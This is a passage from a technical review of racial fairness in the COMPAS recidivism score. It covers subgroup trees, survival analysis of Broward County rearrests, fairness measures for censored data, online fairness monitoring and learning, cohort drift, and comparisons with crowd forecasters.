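Zhang, Gatsonis and Steingrimsson (2025), in *Tree-based methods for estimating heterogeneous model performance and model combining*, let the data choose the subgroups. Their method tries every trait and cut-off and splits the defendants where performance differs most, relative to its sampling error. It repeats this within each part, then prunes splits that do not hold up in cross-validation. The inputs included race, sex, age, charge and number of prior offences. When performance meant the share of non-recidivists correctly left unflagged, the tree they selected most often across 1,000 runs used only prior offences and age. Converted to false positive rates, its results are:

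| Prior offences | Aged 37 or under | Aged 38 or over |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | about 40% | about 10% |
| 4–6 | about 40% | about 40% |
| 7–14 | over 70% | about 40% |
| 15 or more | over 70% | over 70% |

These gaps are much larger than the racial gap, but they largely reflect how COMPAS works. A score built on age and criminal record will flag most young people with long records, including those who are not arrested again, so their high false positive rates do not show that flags are less reliable for them. Race is absent from the tree, which keeps only the largest and most stable splits, but it may still matter once age and record are known. ProPublica adjusted for both in a regression and still found higher scores for Black defendants.

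Zhang and colleagues built the trees on one part of the data and evaluated them on another, a precaution that matters for any such search. An analyst who uses the same cases to find a subgroup and measure its gap will tend to exaggerate the gap, because the search favours groups that look bad partly by chance. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026), which applies a similar tree method to clinical risk models, treats its own subgroup estimates as exploratory for this reason.

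## How racial gaps vary with the length of follow-up

Nearly all the error rates in this dispute are based on whether a defendant had a new arrest within two years. This yes-or-no outcome counts an arrest on day 20 the same as one on day 720, and counts an arrest on day 740 as no arrest. It also requires two years of observation, which many people in Broward did not have. Some left jail too late in the study, and others went back into custody without a new offence, for example after missing a probation meeting.

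Sonabend, Pfisterer and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Group Fairness Metrics for Survival Analysis*, argue that a fixed cut-off works only if it matches the point when decisions are made, which it usually doesn't. Survival analysis, which medical researchers developed to study time until death, avoids the cut-off by using each person's record for as long as it lasts.

### Following five people

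Suppose five men leave jail on the same day:

| Person | Last day observed | Why observation ended |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 100 | New arrest |
| Ben | 200 | Back in custody for a missed probation meeting |
| Carl | 300 | New arrest |
| Dan | 500 | Data collection ended |
| Ed | 730 | Two years passed without an arrest |

Ben and Dan are censored, because nobody knows whether they would have recidivated by day 730. Counting them as non-recidivists gives a two-year recidivism rate of 40% (2 of 5), while leaving them out gives 67% (2 of 3). Leaving them out is much the same mistake that put the extra recidivists into ProPublica's two-year file.

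The Kaplan-Meier method, which D'Arrigo, Leonardis and colleagues (2021) explain in *Methods to Analyse Time-to-Event Data*, uses Ben's first 200 days and Dan's first 500. At each arrest, the analyst multiplies the share still free of arrest by the share of people under observation who avoided arrest that day. On day 100, one of the five people under observation is arrested, so the share still free of arrest falls to 4/5, or 80%. Ben's departure on day 200 doesn't change the share. On day 300, one of the three people remaining is arrested, so the share falls to 80% × 2/3, or 53%. The estimated two-year recidivism rate is therefore 47%. Plotting the share against time gives a survival curve.

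The method assumes that censored people would have recidivated at the same rate as those still under observation. That assumption would be wrong if Ben's missed meeting was a sign that he was more likely to reoffend. If police would otherwise have arrested him on day 201, the true share still free after day 300 would be 40%, not 53%.

### A gap among low-scoring defendants

In *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms*, a 2025 paper since revised, Jessy Xinyi Han, Kristjan Greenewald and Devavrat Shah drew survival curves for Black and white defendants in each COMPAS band. They followed each person from their first release after scoring until a new arrest, a return to custody without a new offence, or the end of the data around 1 April 2016. The median time from release to the end of the data was 27 months, and the longest was 39. Of the 8,690 defendants, 2,410 had a new arrest and 6,280 were censored,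 meaning their follow-up ended without one. The shares below are calculated from these counts.

| Band | Race | Defendants | New arrests | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | White | 2,362 | 409 | 17.3% |
| Low | Black | 2,179 | 492 | 22.6% |
| Medium | White | 799 | 252 | 31.5% |
| Medium | Black | 1,538 | 547 | 35.6% |
| High | White | 396 | 147 | 37.1% |
| High | Black | 1,416 | 563 | 39.8% |

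These shares don't account for differences in follow-up, so Han and colleagues compared the curves with a log-rank test. For each day with an arrest, the analyst calculates how many arrests each group would expect if the curves were the same. If police arrest one person when 600 white and 400 Black defendants are under observation, the expected numbers are 0.6 and 0.4. The test statistic up to day t is

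z(t) = Σ(O − E) / √ΣV

where O and E are the observed and expected arrests in one group, V is the variance due to chance, and the sums cover every day up to t. On a day with a single arrest, V is the product of the two groups' shares, here 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

To find out when a gap appears, they calculated z for every day of follow-up. Checking hundreds of days can produce false alarms, so they shuffled the race labels within each band 2,000 times and recorded the largest absolute value of z that each shuffle produced on any day. If race made no difference, the real labels would be unlikely to produce a larger maximum than 95% of the shuffles.

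In the Low band, the real peak was higher than the peak in every shuffle (p = 0.0005, the smallest value possible with 2,000 shuffles). Black defendants had new arrests sooner and more often than white defendants with the same rating. The difference first crossed the threshold on day 270. The difference was not significant in the Medium band (p = 0.41) or the High band (p = 0.66).

Han and colleagues also fitted a Cox model to the Low band, adjusting for other demographic traits and the charge. Among people still free of arrest at any given time, Black defendants were arrested at 1.25 times the rate of comparable white defendants (95% confidence interval for the hazard ratio, 1.09 to 1.43). ProPublica's Cox model, without these adjustments, gave a hazard ratio of 1.32 for the Low band.

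The results for the Medium and High bands are weak evidence that no gap exists there, because those bands contain far fewer white defendants. Using the raw shares, the gap is 5.3 percentage points in the Low band (margin of error about 2.3), 4.0 points in the Medium band (margin 4.0), and 2.6 points in the High band (margin 5.4). A gap as large as the one in the Low band could easily go undetected in the High band.

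The gap may have begun before day 270, which is when enough arrests had accumulated to detect it. By a standard approximation, if the hazard ratio had been 1.32 from the first day, the test would typically need about 420 arrests to cross the threshold, nearly half of the 901 that eventually occurred in the Low band. An earlier version of the paper put the onset at about seven months and took the lack of a detectable gap before then as a sign that factors outside the score had little or no influence early on. The revised version more cautiously says that shorter studies may lack the statistical power to find such gaps.

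### Three checks

Because white defendants in the Low band more often had the lowest score, Han and colleagues also compared Black and white defendants with the same decile score and combined the results. The gap in the Low band remained significant, but the p-value rose to 0.033. They corrected for testing many days but not for testing three bands. A Bonferroni correction for three bands would require a p-value below 0.017, and only the original result meets that threshold. The evidence for a gap at equal scores is therefore much weaker than for a gap within the band.

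Some defendants may also have received the wrong rating. To test whether such errors would affect the result, the researchers moved a random 10% of the Black defendants in the Low band up to Medium and a random 10% of the white defendants in the Medium band down to Low. They repeated this 100 times, and the gap was statistically significant every time (p ≤ 0.013).

This test is milder than it sounds, because removing Black defendants at random leaves the arrest rate of the rest unchanged on average, and adding about 80 white defendants from the Medium band raises the share of white defendants with a new arrest only from 17.3% to about 17.8%. Any errors that specifically put high-risk Black defendants in the Low band could matter much more.

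For the last check, they counted a return to custody as a competing outcome instead of ordinary censoring, and estimated the chance of a new arrest before any return to custody. In the five-person example, that chance is 40% by day 730, compared with the Kaplan-Meier estimate of 47%, because Ben's return now counts as an outcome of its own. In the Low band, the chance of a new arrest was up to 6.5 percentage points higher for Black defendants (p = 0.0005). Returns to custody did not differ significantly by race in any band, so unequal censoring is unlikely to explain the gap in arrests.

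### Calibration and causes

Comparing people with equal ratings tests calibration, not error rate balance, and Han and colleagues say their idea of parity differs from ProPublica's. If the gap in the Low band is real, it counts against Northpointe's claim that a score means much the same for both groups. But it is the opposite of ProPublica's complaint, because Low ratings understated Black defendants' rate of rearrest. Raising some Black defendants' scores or lowering some white defendants' scores to correct this would tend to widen the gap in false positive rates.

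Flores and colleagues found no significant racial difference in recidivism at equal scores. They studied fewer people, followed them for only two years and combined all ten deciles in one model, so they could have missed a modest gap that appears only at low scores.

Han and colleagues also draw a causal conclusion. They assume that the risk band captures everything in a defendant's recorded background that bears on rearrest, and that race has no direct effect on when a person is rearrested. Under these assumptions, the Black and white curves within a band would match if circumstances outside the score had no direct effect either. The curves differ in the Low band, so they conclude that such circumstances affect when people are rearrested. They suggest unequal access to housing, jobs and support after release as a possible explanation.

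They cite a field experiment in which encouraging people to use re-entry services reduced rearrests, most among Black participants. They also cite a study in which neighbourhood disadvantage increased recidivism among lower-risk people but not higher-risk people, which would fit a gap concentrated in the Low band. Both studies make the explanation plausible, but the Broward file has no information on housing or support services to test it.

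Differences in policing could produce the same curves. Suppose Black and white defendants in the Low band offended equally often, but an offence led to an arrest 50% of the time for Black defendants and 40% of the time for white defendants. The hazard ratio for arrest would then be 0.50/0.40, or 1.25, the same as in the Cox model. Han and colleagues acknowledge that differences in enforcement may contribute. The test can't distinguish an effect of policing from an effect of housing or employment, whether one calls the policing effect a direct effect of race or part of a defendant's circumstances.

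Other causal methods allow for a direct effect of race. In *Causal Fairness for Survival Analysis*, Plečko (2026) splits a gap between survival curves into a direct part, an indirect part that operates through later circumstances, and a part due to background differences such as age. He applied this method to 249,958 intensive care admissions in Australia. By six months, the overall difference in survival between Indigenous and other patients was close to zero because large effects in opposite directions nearly cancelled out. Indigenous patients arrived with more illness, which lowered their survival, but they were younger, which raised it.

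A similar analysis of the Broward data could look for offsetting effects in the Medium and High bands. It would have to assume that no unrecorded factor confounds the comparison, and without data on offending it still could not separate the effects of policing from those of behaviour.

### Fairness measures for censored data

Error rates require a known outcome for everyone, so researchers have adapted other measures to censored records. *Longitudinal Fairness with Censorship* (Zhang and Weiss, 2022) starts from concordance, the share of comparable pairs in which the person who recidivates sooner has the higher predicted risk. Among the five men, six of the ten pairs are comparable: Adam with each of the other four, and Carl with Dan and Ed. Ben can't be compared with Carl because it is unknown whether Ben would have been arrested before day 300.

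Zhang and Weiss compare each member of a group with everyone else in the data and calculate the share of pairs the model ranks in the right order. They call the largest difference between groups concordance imparity. They also check calibration by comparing each group's predicted probabilities at a chosen time with its Kaplan-Meier curve. A model passes if a statistical test finds no significant mismatch in any group. Small groups can pass just because they contain too few people to reveal a mismatch.

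They then built a "fair" random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. Each tree splits people into groups with different survival curves, and the method favours splits that keep imparity low. They tested it on two recidivism datasets, covering 10,325 people from Broward and 432 people who were released from Maryland prisons and followed for a year. About 73% of the records in each were censored.

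| Model | Imparity, Broward | Concordance, Broward | Imparity, Maryland | Concordance, Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cox model | 22.4 | 69.2% | 11.4 | 64.2% |
| Ordinary random forest | 25.3 | 72.6% | 16.5 | 65.6% |
| Best earlier fair model | 11.8 | 72.2% | 9.3 | 59.3% |
| Fair random forest | 9.6 | 76.2% | 8.9 | 69.0% |

In Broward, the fairness criterion raised concordance from 55% to 69% for Black defendants and lowered it from 80% to 79% for everyone else. The starting gap of 25 points is surprising because Larson and colleagues had found almost equal concordance for the COMPAS scores themselves. Zhang and Weiss don't discuss the contrast, so their result may reflect the models they trained more than COMPAS. In the Maryland file, only about 114 people recidivated, too few to draw a firm conclusion from the difference between 8.9 and 9.3.

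Sonabend and colleagues tested whether such measures detect a known bias. They took 29 survival datasets, none of them about recidivism, and scrambled the predictors for a growing share of one group. The average gap in concordance rose from 3.4 points with no scrambling to 13.8 points with 90% scrambled. One calibration measure also responded to the bias, but another did so much less clearly. Some gap will appear by chance even when the groups are alike, as the 3.4-point result shows.

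Scrambled predictors worsen the ranking within a group, and concordance is well suited to detecting this. It is much less sensitive to scores that are too high for a whole group. As with AUC, adding two points to every Black defendant's score would not change the order within either group. It would put some mixed pairs in the wrong order, but Zhang and Weiss count each mixed pair once for each group, so these errors would not show up as a disadvantage to either.

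Wang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) address this in *Towards Fair Predictions* by separating the mixed pairs by who had the event first. The two added points would improve the ranking in pairs where the Black defendant recidivated first and worsen it in pairs where the white defendant did. That difference is closer to what ProPublica objected to than a comparison of overall concordance is. However, Wang and colleagues tested their measure on heart disease, not recidivism.

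## Monitoring and limiting group errors while a predictor is in use

ProPublica's audit looked back at people whom Broward County had scored two or three years earlier. An agency still using a score would want to detect unequal errors sooner, but a two-year forecast limits how soon it can. If police rearrest a low-rated defendant on day 20, the agency can immediately count the rating as a false negative, but it has to wait the full two years to count a high rating as a false positive, because police could still arrest the defendant until then.

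An agency that recorded each rearrest at once, but waited two years to record anyone as a non-recidivist, would have far too many recidivists in its data for a long time. ProPublica's two-year file had a similar fault. The simplest remedy is to hold back every record for the full two years, whatever happens in between. (Survival analysis can use incomplete follow-up, but it doesn't produce ordinary error rates.)

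### A replay of the Broward records

In *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness*, Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2025) wrote a monitor, a program that runs alongside a predictor and updates its statistics with each new event. They fed it the Broward records in date order, as if the scores and arrests were happening live. The monitor counted a defendant's record only after 730 days. It compared groups on the false positive rate and on the share of recidivists flagged, and raised an alarm if either differed by more than ten percentage points.

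The monitor raised an alarm about the gap between Black and white defendants less than a month after the first two-year outcomes became available, and the gap stayed well above the limit from then on. The monitor counted scores above 6 as high risk. Baumeister and colleagues attribute this threshold to ProPublica, but ProPublica flagged everyone who scored above 4.

The first few cases can easily produce a large gap by chance. To steady the early estimates, the monitor starts each group with 100 imaginary cases, half of them flagged:

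estimated rate = (flagged + 50) / (cases + 100)

When each group has 100 real cases, a true gap of 21 points therefore appears as 10.5 points. The imaginary cases matter less as real ones accumulate, but they can create a false gap if one group is much smaller. Suppose the true false positive rate is 10% in two groups, and the monitor has data on 300 non-recidivists from one and 50 from the other. It would estimate rates of 20% and 37% and raise a false alarm. This effect can't explain the result for Black and white defendants, who have similar numbers of non-recidivists in the Broward file, but it could affect comparisons with the small Asian and Native American groups.

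The first scores in the file date from January 2013, so the alarm would have come by early February 2015, about 15 months before ProPublica published. The county had already scored everyone in the file before the alarm would have come. Baumeister and colleagues argue that a two-year wait for a result matters little for a tool in long use. This is fair for Broward, which used COMPAS for perhaps a decade, if the monitor had been running from the start.

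A replay can't show how the county would have responded to the alarm. Judges might have begun to discount high scores, which would have changed who stayed in jail and therefore whose outcomes the monitor could observe next. The replay also used arrests that ProPublica had matched to scores afterwards, whereas a live monitor would need court, jail and scoring records linked as events happened. The researchers already knew that the file contained a large gap, so detecting it reveals little about how often the monitor would miss a small gap or raise a false alarm about a fair tool.

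Their simulations give some idea of how often false alarms occur. In one, an algorithm assigned university places and was designed to keep acceptance rates equal for men and women. With 54 imaginary cases and an allowed gap of 0.085, the monitor raised 1,031 alarms over 2,000 rounds of 100 applicants each. With other settings, the monitor was much better at distinguishing this algorithm from one that picked applicants at random. An agency would have to find suitable settings by simulation, and even then it would have no guaranteed limit on false alarms.

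### The trouble with checking repeatedly

A conventional significance test limits false alarms only if the analyst fixes the sample size in advance and tests once. Repeated tests raise the chance of a false alarm, just as testing many subgroups does. If an agency tests each month's new cases for a racial gap at the 5% level, a fair tool has a 71% chance of triggering at least one false alarm in two years, provided that the months are independent. If the agency instead tests all the accumulated data each month, the chance grows more slowly but still rises with every test.

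An analyst can compensate by halving the significance level at each check, starting at 2.5%, so that the levels never add up to more than 5%. By the tenth check the level is 0.005%, and the test will detect a gap only if the gap or the batch of cases is very large. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, ran repeated tests on stored data with and without this correction. False alarm rates sometimes reached about 50% without it, but the corrected tests were slow to detect real gaps.

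### Auditing by betting

Chugg and colleagues propose a test that an auditor can check after every case and stop at any time. It works like a series of bets by someone who starts with $1 and suspects that a score has different false positive rates for Black and white defendants.

1. The auditor takes the next Black defendant and the next white defendant whose two years have passed without recidivism.
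2. Before learning whether the score flagged them, the bettor picks a stake λ between −0.5 and 0.5. A positive stake is a bet that flags are more common among the Black defendants, and a negative stake is a bet on the reverse.
3. The auditor multiplies the bettor's wealth by 1 + λ(B − W), where B is 1 if the score flagged the Black defendant and 0 if not, and W is the same for the white defendant.
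4. If the wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the acceptable chance of a false alarm, the auditor stops and declares that the rates differ. For α = 5%, the target is $20.

With a constant stake of 0.4, the first six pairs might go like this:

| Pair | Black defendant | White defendant | Multiplier | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flagged | Not flagged | 1.4 | $1.40 |
| 2 | Not flagged | Not flagged | 1 | $1.40 |
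| 3 | Not flagged | Flagged | 0.6 | $0.84 |
| 4 | Flagged | Not flagged | 1.4 | $1.18 |
| 5 | Flagged | Flagged | 1 | $1.18 |
| 6 | Flagged | Not flagged | 1.4 | $1.65 |

If the two rates are equal, multipliers of 1.4 and 0.6 are equally likely, so the bettor's expected wealth stays at $1 however long the game lasts. Ville's inequality then limits the chance of ever reaching $20 to 1 in 20. If the chance were higher, a bettor who quit on reaching $20 would end up with more than $1 on average, which is impossible in a fair game. The limit covers the whole sequence of checks, so frequent checking does not weaken it.

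If the rates differ, the bettor's wealth tends to grow exponentially. At ProPublica's false positive rates of 44.9% and 23.5%, a stake of 0.4 would typically reach $20 after about 60 pairs. About 99 white non-recidivists entered the Broward file each month, so 60 pairs would take a little under three weeks. A real bettor would need longer because they wouldn't know the best stake. In Chugg and colleagues' method, the stake starts at zero and is adjusted after each pair based on which bets would have paid off so far.

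When base rates differ, hardly any useful score has exactly equal error rates, so a test of exact equality will eventually reject almost any tool. The auditor can instead allow a gap of ε. The bettor splits the money between two games, one for each direction of the gap, with multipliers of 1 + λ(B − W − ε) and 1 + λ(W − B − ε). The money in a game now has to reach 2/α times its starting stake, or 40 times for α = 5%. The bound on the expected number of cases grows roughly with 1/(gap − ε)². In Broward, where the gap was 21.4 points, allowing ten points would leave 11.4 to detect and would multiply the bound by about three and a half and by a smaller logarithmic factor.

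The experiments used data on credit defaults, income and health insurance, not COMPAS. At a given false alarm rate, the betting method nearly always detected unfair models sooner than repeated conventional tests did. When the researchers replaced a fair income model with an unfair one after 400 steps, the betting method detected the switch and kept false alarms within the limit, but the conventional test with halved significance levels sometimes exceeded its false alarm limit.

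*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* uses a cruder monitor, CUSUM (cumulative sum), to track the gap between groups in the share of people flagged. At each check, the monitor adds the amount by which the gap exceeds 0.11 to a running total, and it raises an alarm when the total passes 0.1. The share flagged is known immediately, so there is no two-year wait. But this measure does not account for who recidivates, so in Broward it would count the difference in base rates as unfairness.

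For three models trained on the COMPAS data and then adjusted to reduce this gap, the alarm went off within two checks. The paper acknowledges that seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant largely determined the measured gaps. With groups of fewer than 30 people excluded, the gaps were between 16 and 20 points, still large enough to trigger an alarm at the second check.

### Learning with a guarantee for every group

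Monitoring only detects errors, but an agency could also let the predictor change as outcomes arrive, which computer scientists call online learning. They judge such a predictor by its regret, which is how many more mistakes it makes than the best single rule on a list, chosen in hindsight. If the predictor makes 340 mistakes about 1,000 people and the best rule would have made 310, the regret is 30.

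A predictor can have low overall regret and still predict poorly for one group. Suppose 100 of the people it scores are women under 25, and it makes 45 mistakes about them when another rule would have made 25. Its regret for that group is the difference, 20. An agency could run a separate learner for each group if the groups didn't overlap, but a Black woman of 22 belongs to several.

Blum and Lykouris (2019), in *Advancing subgroup fairness via sleeping experts*, solve this with a technique from the 1990s. An "expert" is any rule that makes predictions, and it "sleeps" when it isn't used for the current case. The learner makes a copy of each rule for each group it might apply to. For the 22-year-old Black woman, the general rules and the copies for women, Black people and under-25s are awake, and the copies for men are asleep. The learner picks one of the awake rules at random, with higher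 odds for those that have outperformed the learner's own predictions when awake. Once the outcome is known, it updates only the rules that were awake.

For a group g that appears T(g) times, the regret is at most of the order of

√(T(g) × log N)

where N is the total number of general rules and copies. With ten general rules and ten copies for each of nine groups, N is 100. Leaving aside a constant factor, the bound works out as follows:

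| Times the group appears | Extra mistakes | Extra mistakes per 100 people |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15 | 30 |
| 400 | 43 | 11 |
| 40,000 | 429 | 1.1 |

The guarantee is nearly useless for a group of 50 and strong for a group of 40,000. Increasing the number of rules from 100 to 10,000 raises the bound by only 41%. The guarantee also holds for any sequence of people, even if the population changes unexpectedly.

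The method assumes that each outcome is known before the next person arrives. A court would have to wait two years for an outcome, and it would never learn what a detained person would have done if released. Blum and Lykouris extend the method to cases where only one of the two decisions reveals the outcome. The algorithm must then sometimes choose that decision just to reveal the outcome. For a group of 1,000 in a stream of 10,000 people with six groups, the best of their three bounds is 4.6 times as large as when every outcome is revealed. In a pretrial setting, the method would mean releasing some people at random to learn from them, which few courts would accept.

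The original method also needs a separate copy of every rule for every group, which is impossible if the rules are, for example, all linear equations. *Oracle Efficient Algorithms for Groupwise Regret* (Acharya, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, 2023) instead trains one learner per group and uses the sleeping-experts method to choose among them. When predicting medical costs and incomes, this method did better for each group than a single learner did. For some groups it also beat the best linear equation fitted to that group in hindsight, because it could mix equations where groups overlapped. *Online Minimax Multiobjective Optimization* (Lee, Noarov and colleagues, 2022) derives a similar guarantee and multicalibration from one general method.

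The slow improvement for small groups is unavoidable in general, but *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning* (Sun, Chzhen and colleagues, 2026) identifies cases where learning is faster. When a predictor is trained on a fixed sample, its excess error for a group with n members in the sample normally shrinks like 1/√n, so halving the error takes four times as many people. Under the paper's condition, the error shrinks like 1/n, so halving it takes only twice as many. The condition is met, for example, if everyone's chance of the outcome is some distance from 50% and a rule on the list always predicts the likelier outcome. Recidivism seems unlikely to meet the condition this way, because only slightly more than half of the Broward defendants with Medium ratings recidivated, so many individual chances are probably close to 50%.

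### Total mistakes and error rates

These guarantees cover the total number of mistakes, not false positive and false negative rates. Blum and Lykouris proved that a comparable guarantee for the average of the two rates is sometimes impossible, even with unlimited data.

Suppose 100 people belong to both group A and group B, 50 of them will recidivate, and nothing recorded about them reveals which 50. Group A has 950 other members, none of whom will recidivate, and group B has 950 others, all of whom will. A rule can correctly predict the outcome for everyone outside the overlap.

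| Rule for the 100 shared members | Average of the two error rates, A | Average of the two error rates, B |
|---|---|---|
| Flag all | 2.5% | 50% |
| Flag none | 50% | 2.5% |
| Flag half at random | 26.25% | 26.25% |

Group A does best if the rule flags all 100 people, because its only recidivists are among them and missing them would be a serious error. Group B does best if the rule flags none. Any choice produces 50 mistakes on average, so the two groups don't conflict over total mistakes.

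Blum and Lykouris cite a 2018 paper by Blum, Gunasekar, Lykouris and Srebro on a related problem, whether a learner can combine non-discriminatory predictors online and preserve that property. The combined predictions can have unequal error rates across groups even if each predictor's rates are equal. Suppose one predictor has a false positive rate of 20% in both groups, another has 40% in both, and the learner switches from the first to the second halfway through. If group A has 300 non-recidivists in the first half and 100 in the second, and group B has the reverse, the combined false positive rates are 25% for A and 35% for B.

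### Choosing among classifiers on a COMPAS stream

Kher, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers*, tested a way to choose among trained predictors while they are in use. They trained 18 classifiers on 3,166 Black and white defendants from Broward County, using age, sex, charge and criminal record but not the COMPAS score. They then drew a stream of 50,000 cases at random from 2,112 other defendants, so each person appeared about 24 times on average.

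For each new case, the method picks one classifier, sees only that classifier's prediction, and later learns whether it was right. The aim is to find the classifier with the highest value of

accuracy − λ × gap

where the gap is the difference between the shares of Black and white defendants whom the classifier flags, and λ is how much the agency cares about it. (This λ has nothing to do with the bettor's stake.) The method, called Thompson sampling, keeps a range of plausible values for each classifier's accuracy and gap. It draws one value at random from each range and uses the classifier that looks best on those draws. Poorly understood classifiers have wide ranges, so they still get an occasional turn.

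These are some of the classifiers it could choose from:

| Classifier | Accuracy | Gap in share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 67.1% | 26.2 points |
| Logistic regression with a mild fairness penalty | 66.0% | 19.2 points |
| Boosted trees, second of six adjusted thresholds | 64.6% | 15.5 points |
| Boosted trees, sixth of six adjusted thresholds | 55.9% | 3.1 points |

If λ is 0.5, meaning one point of accuracy counts as much as two points of gap, the third of these is the best of all 18. The mild penalty narrows the gap by seven points and lowers accuracy by about one, but almost eliminating the gap lowers accuracy by eleven points. The classifier is then hardly useful, since predicting that nobody will recidivate would be right 53% of the time with no gap.

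The gap does not directly measure error rates. Kher and colleagues explain how to use error rates instead, but fairness could then be estimated only after outcomes were known. In their main experiments, which used other datasets, Thompson sampling had the lowest regret in 12 of 14 comparisons. It did worse on streams of 10,000 cases or fewer and when delays were long. Broward assessed 18,610 people in two years, so a real county would have both a short stream and a long delay.

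None of these experiments took place in a working court or jail. Baumeister and colleagues replayed stored Broward records, Kher and colleagues sampled from those records, and the CUSUM monitor ran on a simulated series of checks. The betting test and the learner of Acharya and colleagues have results only on stored data from outside criminal justice. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* describes a commercial Amazon service that recalculates bias measures on live data at set intervals. A justice agency may be using something similar, but none of these papers reports a case.

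### Predictors that age

A predictor can also go wrong without anyone changing it, because the people it scores change. Montana, Nagin and colleagues (2023) measured this in *Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement*, using a long-running study of 1,057 people who grew up in Chicago. They trained models on people born between 1979 and 1988 to predict arrest between the ages of 17 and 24, then applied the models to people born in the mid-1990s.

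The simpler model used six familiar risk factors, including sex, race, self-control and family poverty. It was well calibrated for the older group but overpredicted arrests in the younger group by 89%. A model with 35 factors overpredicted them by 56%. Crime had fallen in the meantime, but lowering all the predictions by the same proportion would not have fixed the models. Of the younger people placed in the riskiest quarter by models trained on the older group, on average only 53% were also placed there by models trained on the younger group. Adding recent arrests as a predictor did not remove the problem.

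The old models overpredicted for every racial group. These figures follow from the calibration slopes that Montana and colleagues report:

| Group | Overprediction, six factors | Overprediction, 35 factors |
|---|---|---|
| White and other | 122% | 79% |
| Black | 67% | 43% |
| Latino | 104% | 61% |

If these differences are real, a predictor can also stop meeting Northpointe's standard of fairness as it ages. In the older group, people given a 30% prediction by the simpler model had nearly the same arrest rate regardless of race. In the younger group, the rate was about 18% for Black people and 13.5% for white people. But the samples are small, with 386 Black and 242 white or other participants across both age groups. An earlier study, *Social change and cohort differences in group-based arrest trajectories* (2021), found no significant interaction between birth cohort and race. The overprediction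 is much better established than the racial differences in it.

The Chicago study covers first arrests in the general population, not recidivism among defendants. Still, COMPAS has an obvious weakness of this kind, because its deciles rank people against a norm group from the past. If rearrest rates fall, a score of 7 corresponds to a lower risk than before. Comparing only groups could miss this change if rates fell equally for everyone, so an agency would also need to check the rearrest rate at each score from year to year. Retraining helps only in part, because the most recent people with complete two-year outcomes were scored two years ago.

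## Experiments against simple models and human forecasters

Regardless of its error rates across groups, COMPAS would be hard to justify if a cheaper method predicted just as well. Julia Dressel, then a student at Dartmouth College, and the computer scientist Hany Farid tested this in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018). They asked people recruited online to predict the same arrests that COMPAS was meant to predict.

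### Online workers and a two-variable formula

Dressel and Farid drew 1,000 defendants at random from ProPublica's two-year file and hired two sets of 400 workers through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Each worker read 50 short descriptions of defendants and predicted whether each person would commit another crime within two years. Each description gave seven facts: age, sex, the current charge, whether it was a felony or a misdemeanour, and the numbers of adult convictions, juvenile felonies and juvenile misdemeanours. The descriptions for the second set of workers also gave the defendant's race.

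After every answer, workers saw whether they had been right and how accurate they had been so far. They earned $1 for the task and a $5 bonus if they were right more than 65% of the time.

*Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?* (Bansak, 2018) reports that individual workers who did not know the defendant's race predicted recidivism with 38% to 80% accuracy, with a mean of 62%. The majority vote of the twenty workers who judged each defendant was right 67.0% of the time when they did not know the defendant's race and 66.5% when they did. COMPAS was correct for 65.2% of the same defendants, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018).

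Pacific Standard's *Does Big Data Belong in Courtrooms?* reports that the workers and COMPAS both had false positive rates close to 40% for Black defendants and below 30% for white defendants. The gap appeared even among workers who did not know the defendants' race. Age and criminal record are therefore enough to produce a gap like the one ProPublica found, without a biased formula or a prejudiced judge.

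Dressel and Farid also fitted a logistic regression with only two inputs, age and number of prior convictions. Chicago Booth's *Who Is Most Likely to Commit Another Crime?* reports that this model did slightly better than COMPAS.

### Three replies

Besides correcting the figure of 137 inputs, equivant suspected that Dressel and Farid had built and tested the two-variable model on the same data, which can make a model look more accurate than it is. This objection is weak because a model with two coefficients and thousands of cases has little room to fit chance patterns. A stronger objection is that nobody had tested the model outside Broward. The company also took the study as good news, since a crowd is known to forecast better than its average member and COMPAS had roughly matched a crowd's accuracy.

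In *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*, Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues argued that the study had given the workers an unfair advantage. The descriptions left out nearly everything irrelevant, whereas a judge has to pick the useful facts out of a thick file. The workers also learned from feedback, while judges rarely find out what happens to the people they release. Holsinger and colleagues expected the workers' forecasts to be much less accurate without that feedback. They also pointed out that COMPAS had outperformed the average individual by a statistically significant margin, and speculated that workers might have looked up the causes of crime to earn the bonus.

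Bansak objected that courts need probabilities, not just yes-or-no predictions. He treated the share of the 20 workers who answered yes as a predicted probability and compared it with the actual rate of recidivism. Too many of these shares were near 0% or 100%. Two statistical models trained on the same seven facts were much better calibrated.

Part of this overconfidence comes from treating the share of workers who answered yes as a probability. If all 20 workers think a defendant has a 60% chance of rearrest, all 20 will answer yes, and the share will be 100%. Bansak is right that such shares make poor probabilities, but Dressel and Farid had not asked the workers for probabilities. Bansak also compared the workers with models fitted to Broward data rather than with COMPAS, so his result is stronger evidence for statistical prediction in general than for COMPAS.

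### Varying the conditions

Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) tested several of these objections in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*. They collected 32,250 probability forecasts from 645 Mechanical Turk workers and offered a bonus that rewarded honest estimates. They randomly assigned workers to receive feedback or not, and counted only the last ten answers from those who received it, once they had had time to learn.

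They used the same 1,000 Broward defendants for two outcomes, any new arrest and a new violent arrest. For comparison, they fitted their own logistic regression on the other 6,214 people in the file, using the same facts that the workers saw.

| Outcome | Base rate | Workers, no feedback | Workers, feedback | COMPAS | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any new arrest | 48% | 62% | 64% | 65% | 68% |
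| Violent arrest | 11% | 60% | 83% | 89% | 89% |

The original finding holds for general recidivism. Removing the feedback lowered the workers' accuracy by only two percentage points, far less than Holsinger and colleagues had expected. For violent recidivism, it lowered accuracy by 23 points. Without feedback, the workers predicted far too many violent arrests, even though the base rate was repeatedly shown in the survey. COMPAS was 89% accurate for violence, but predicting that nobody would be arrested for violence would have been equally accurate.

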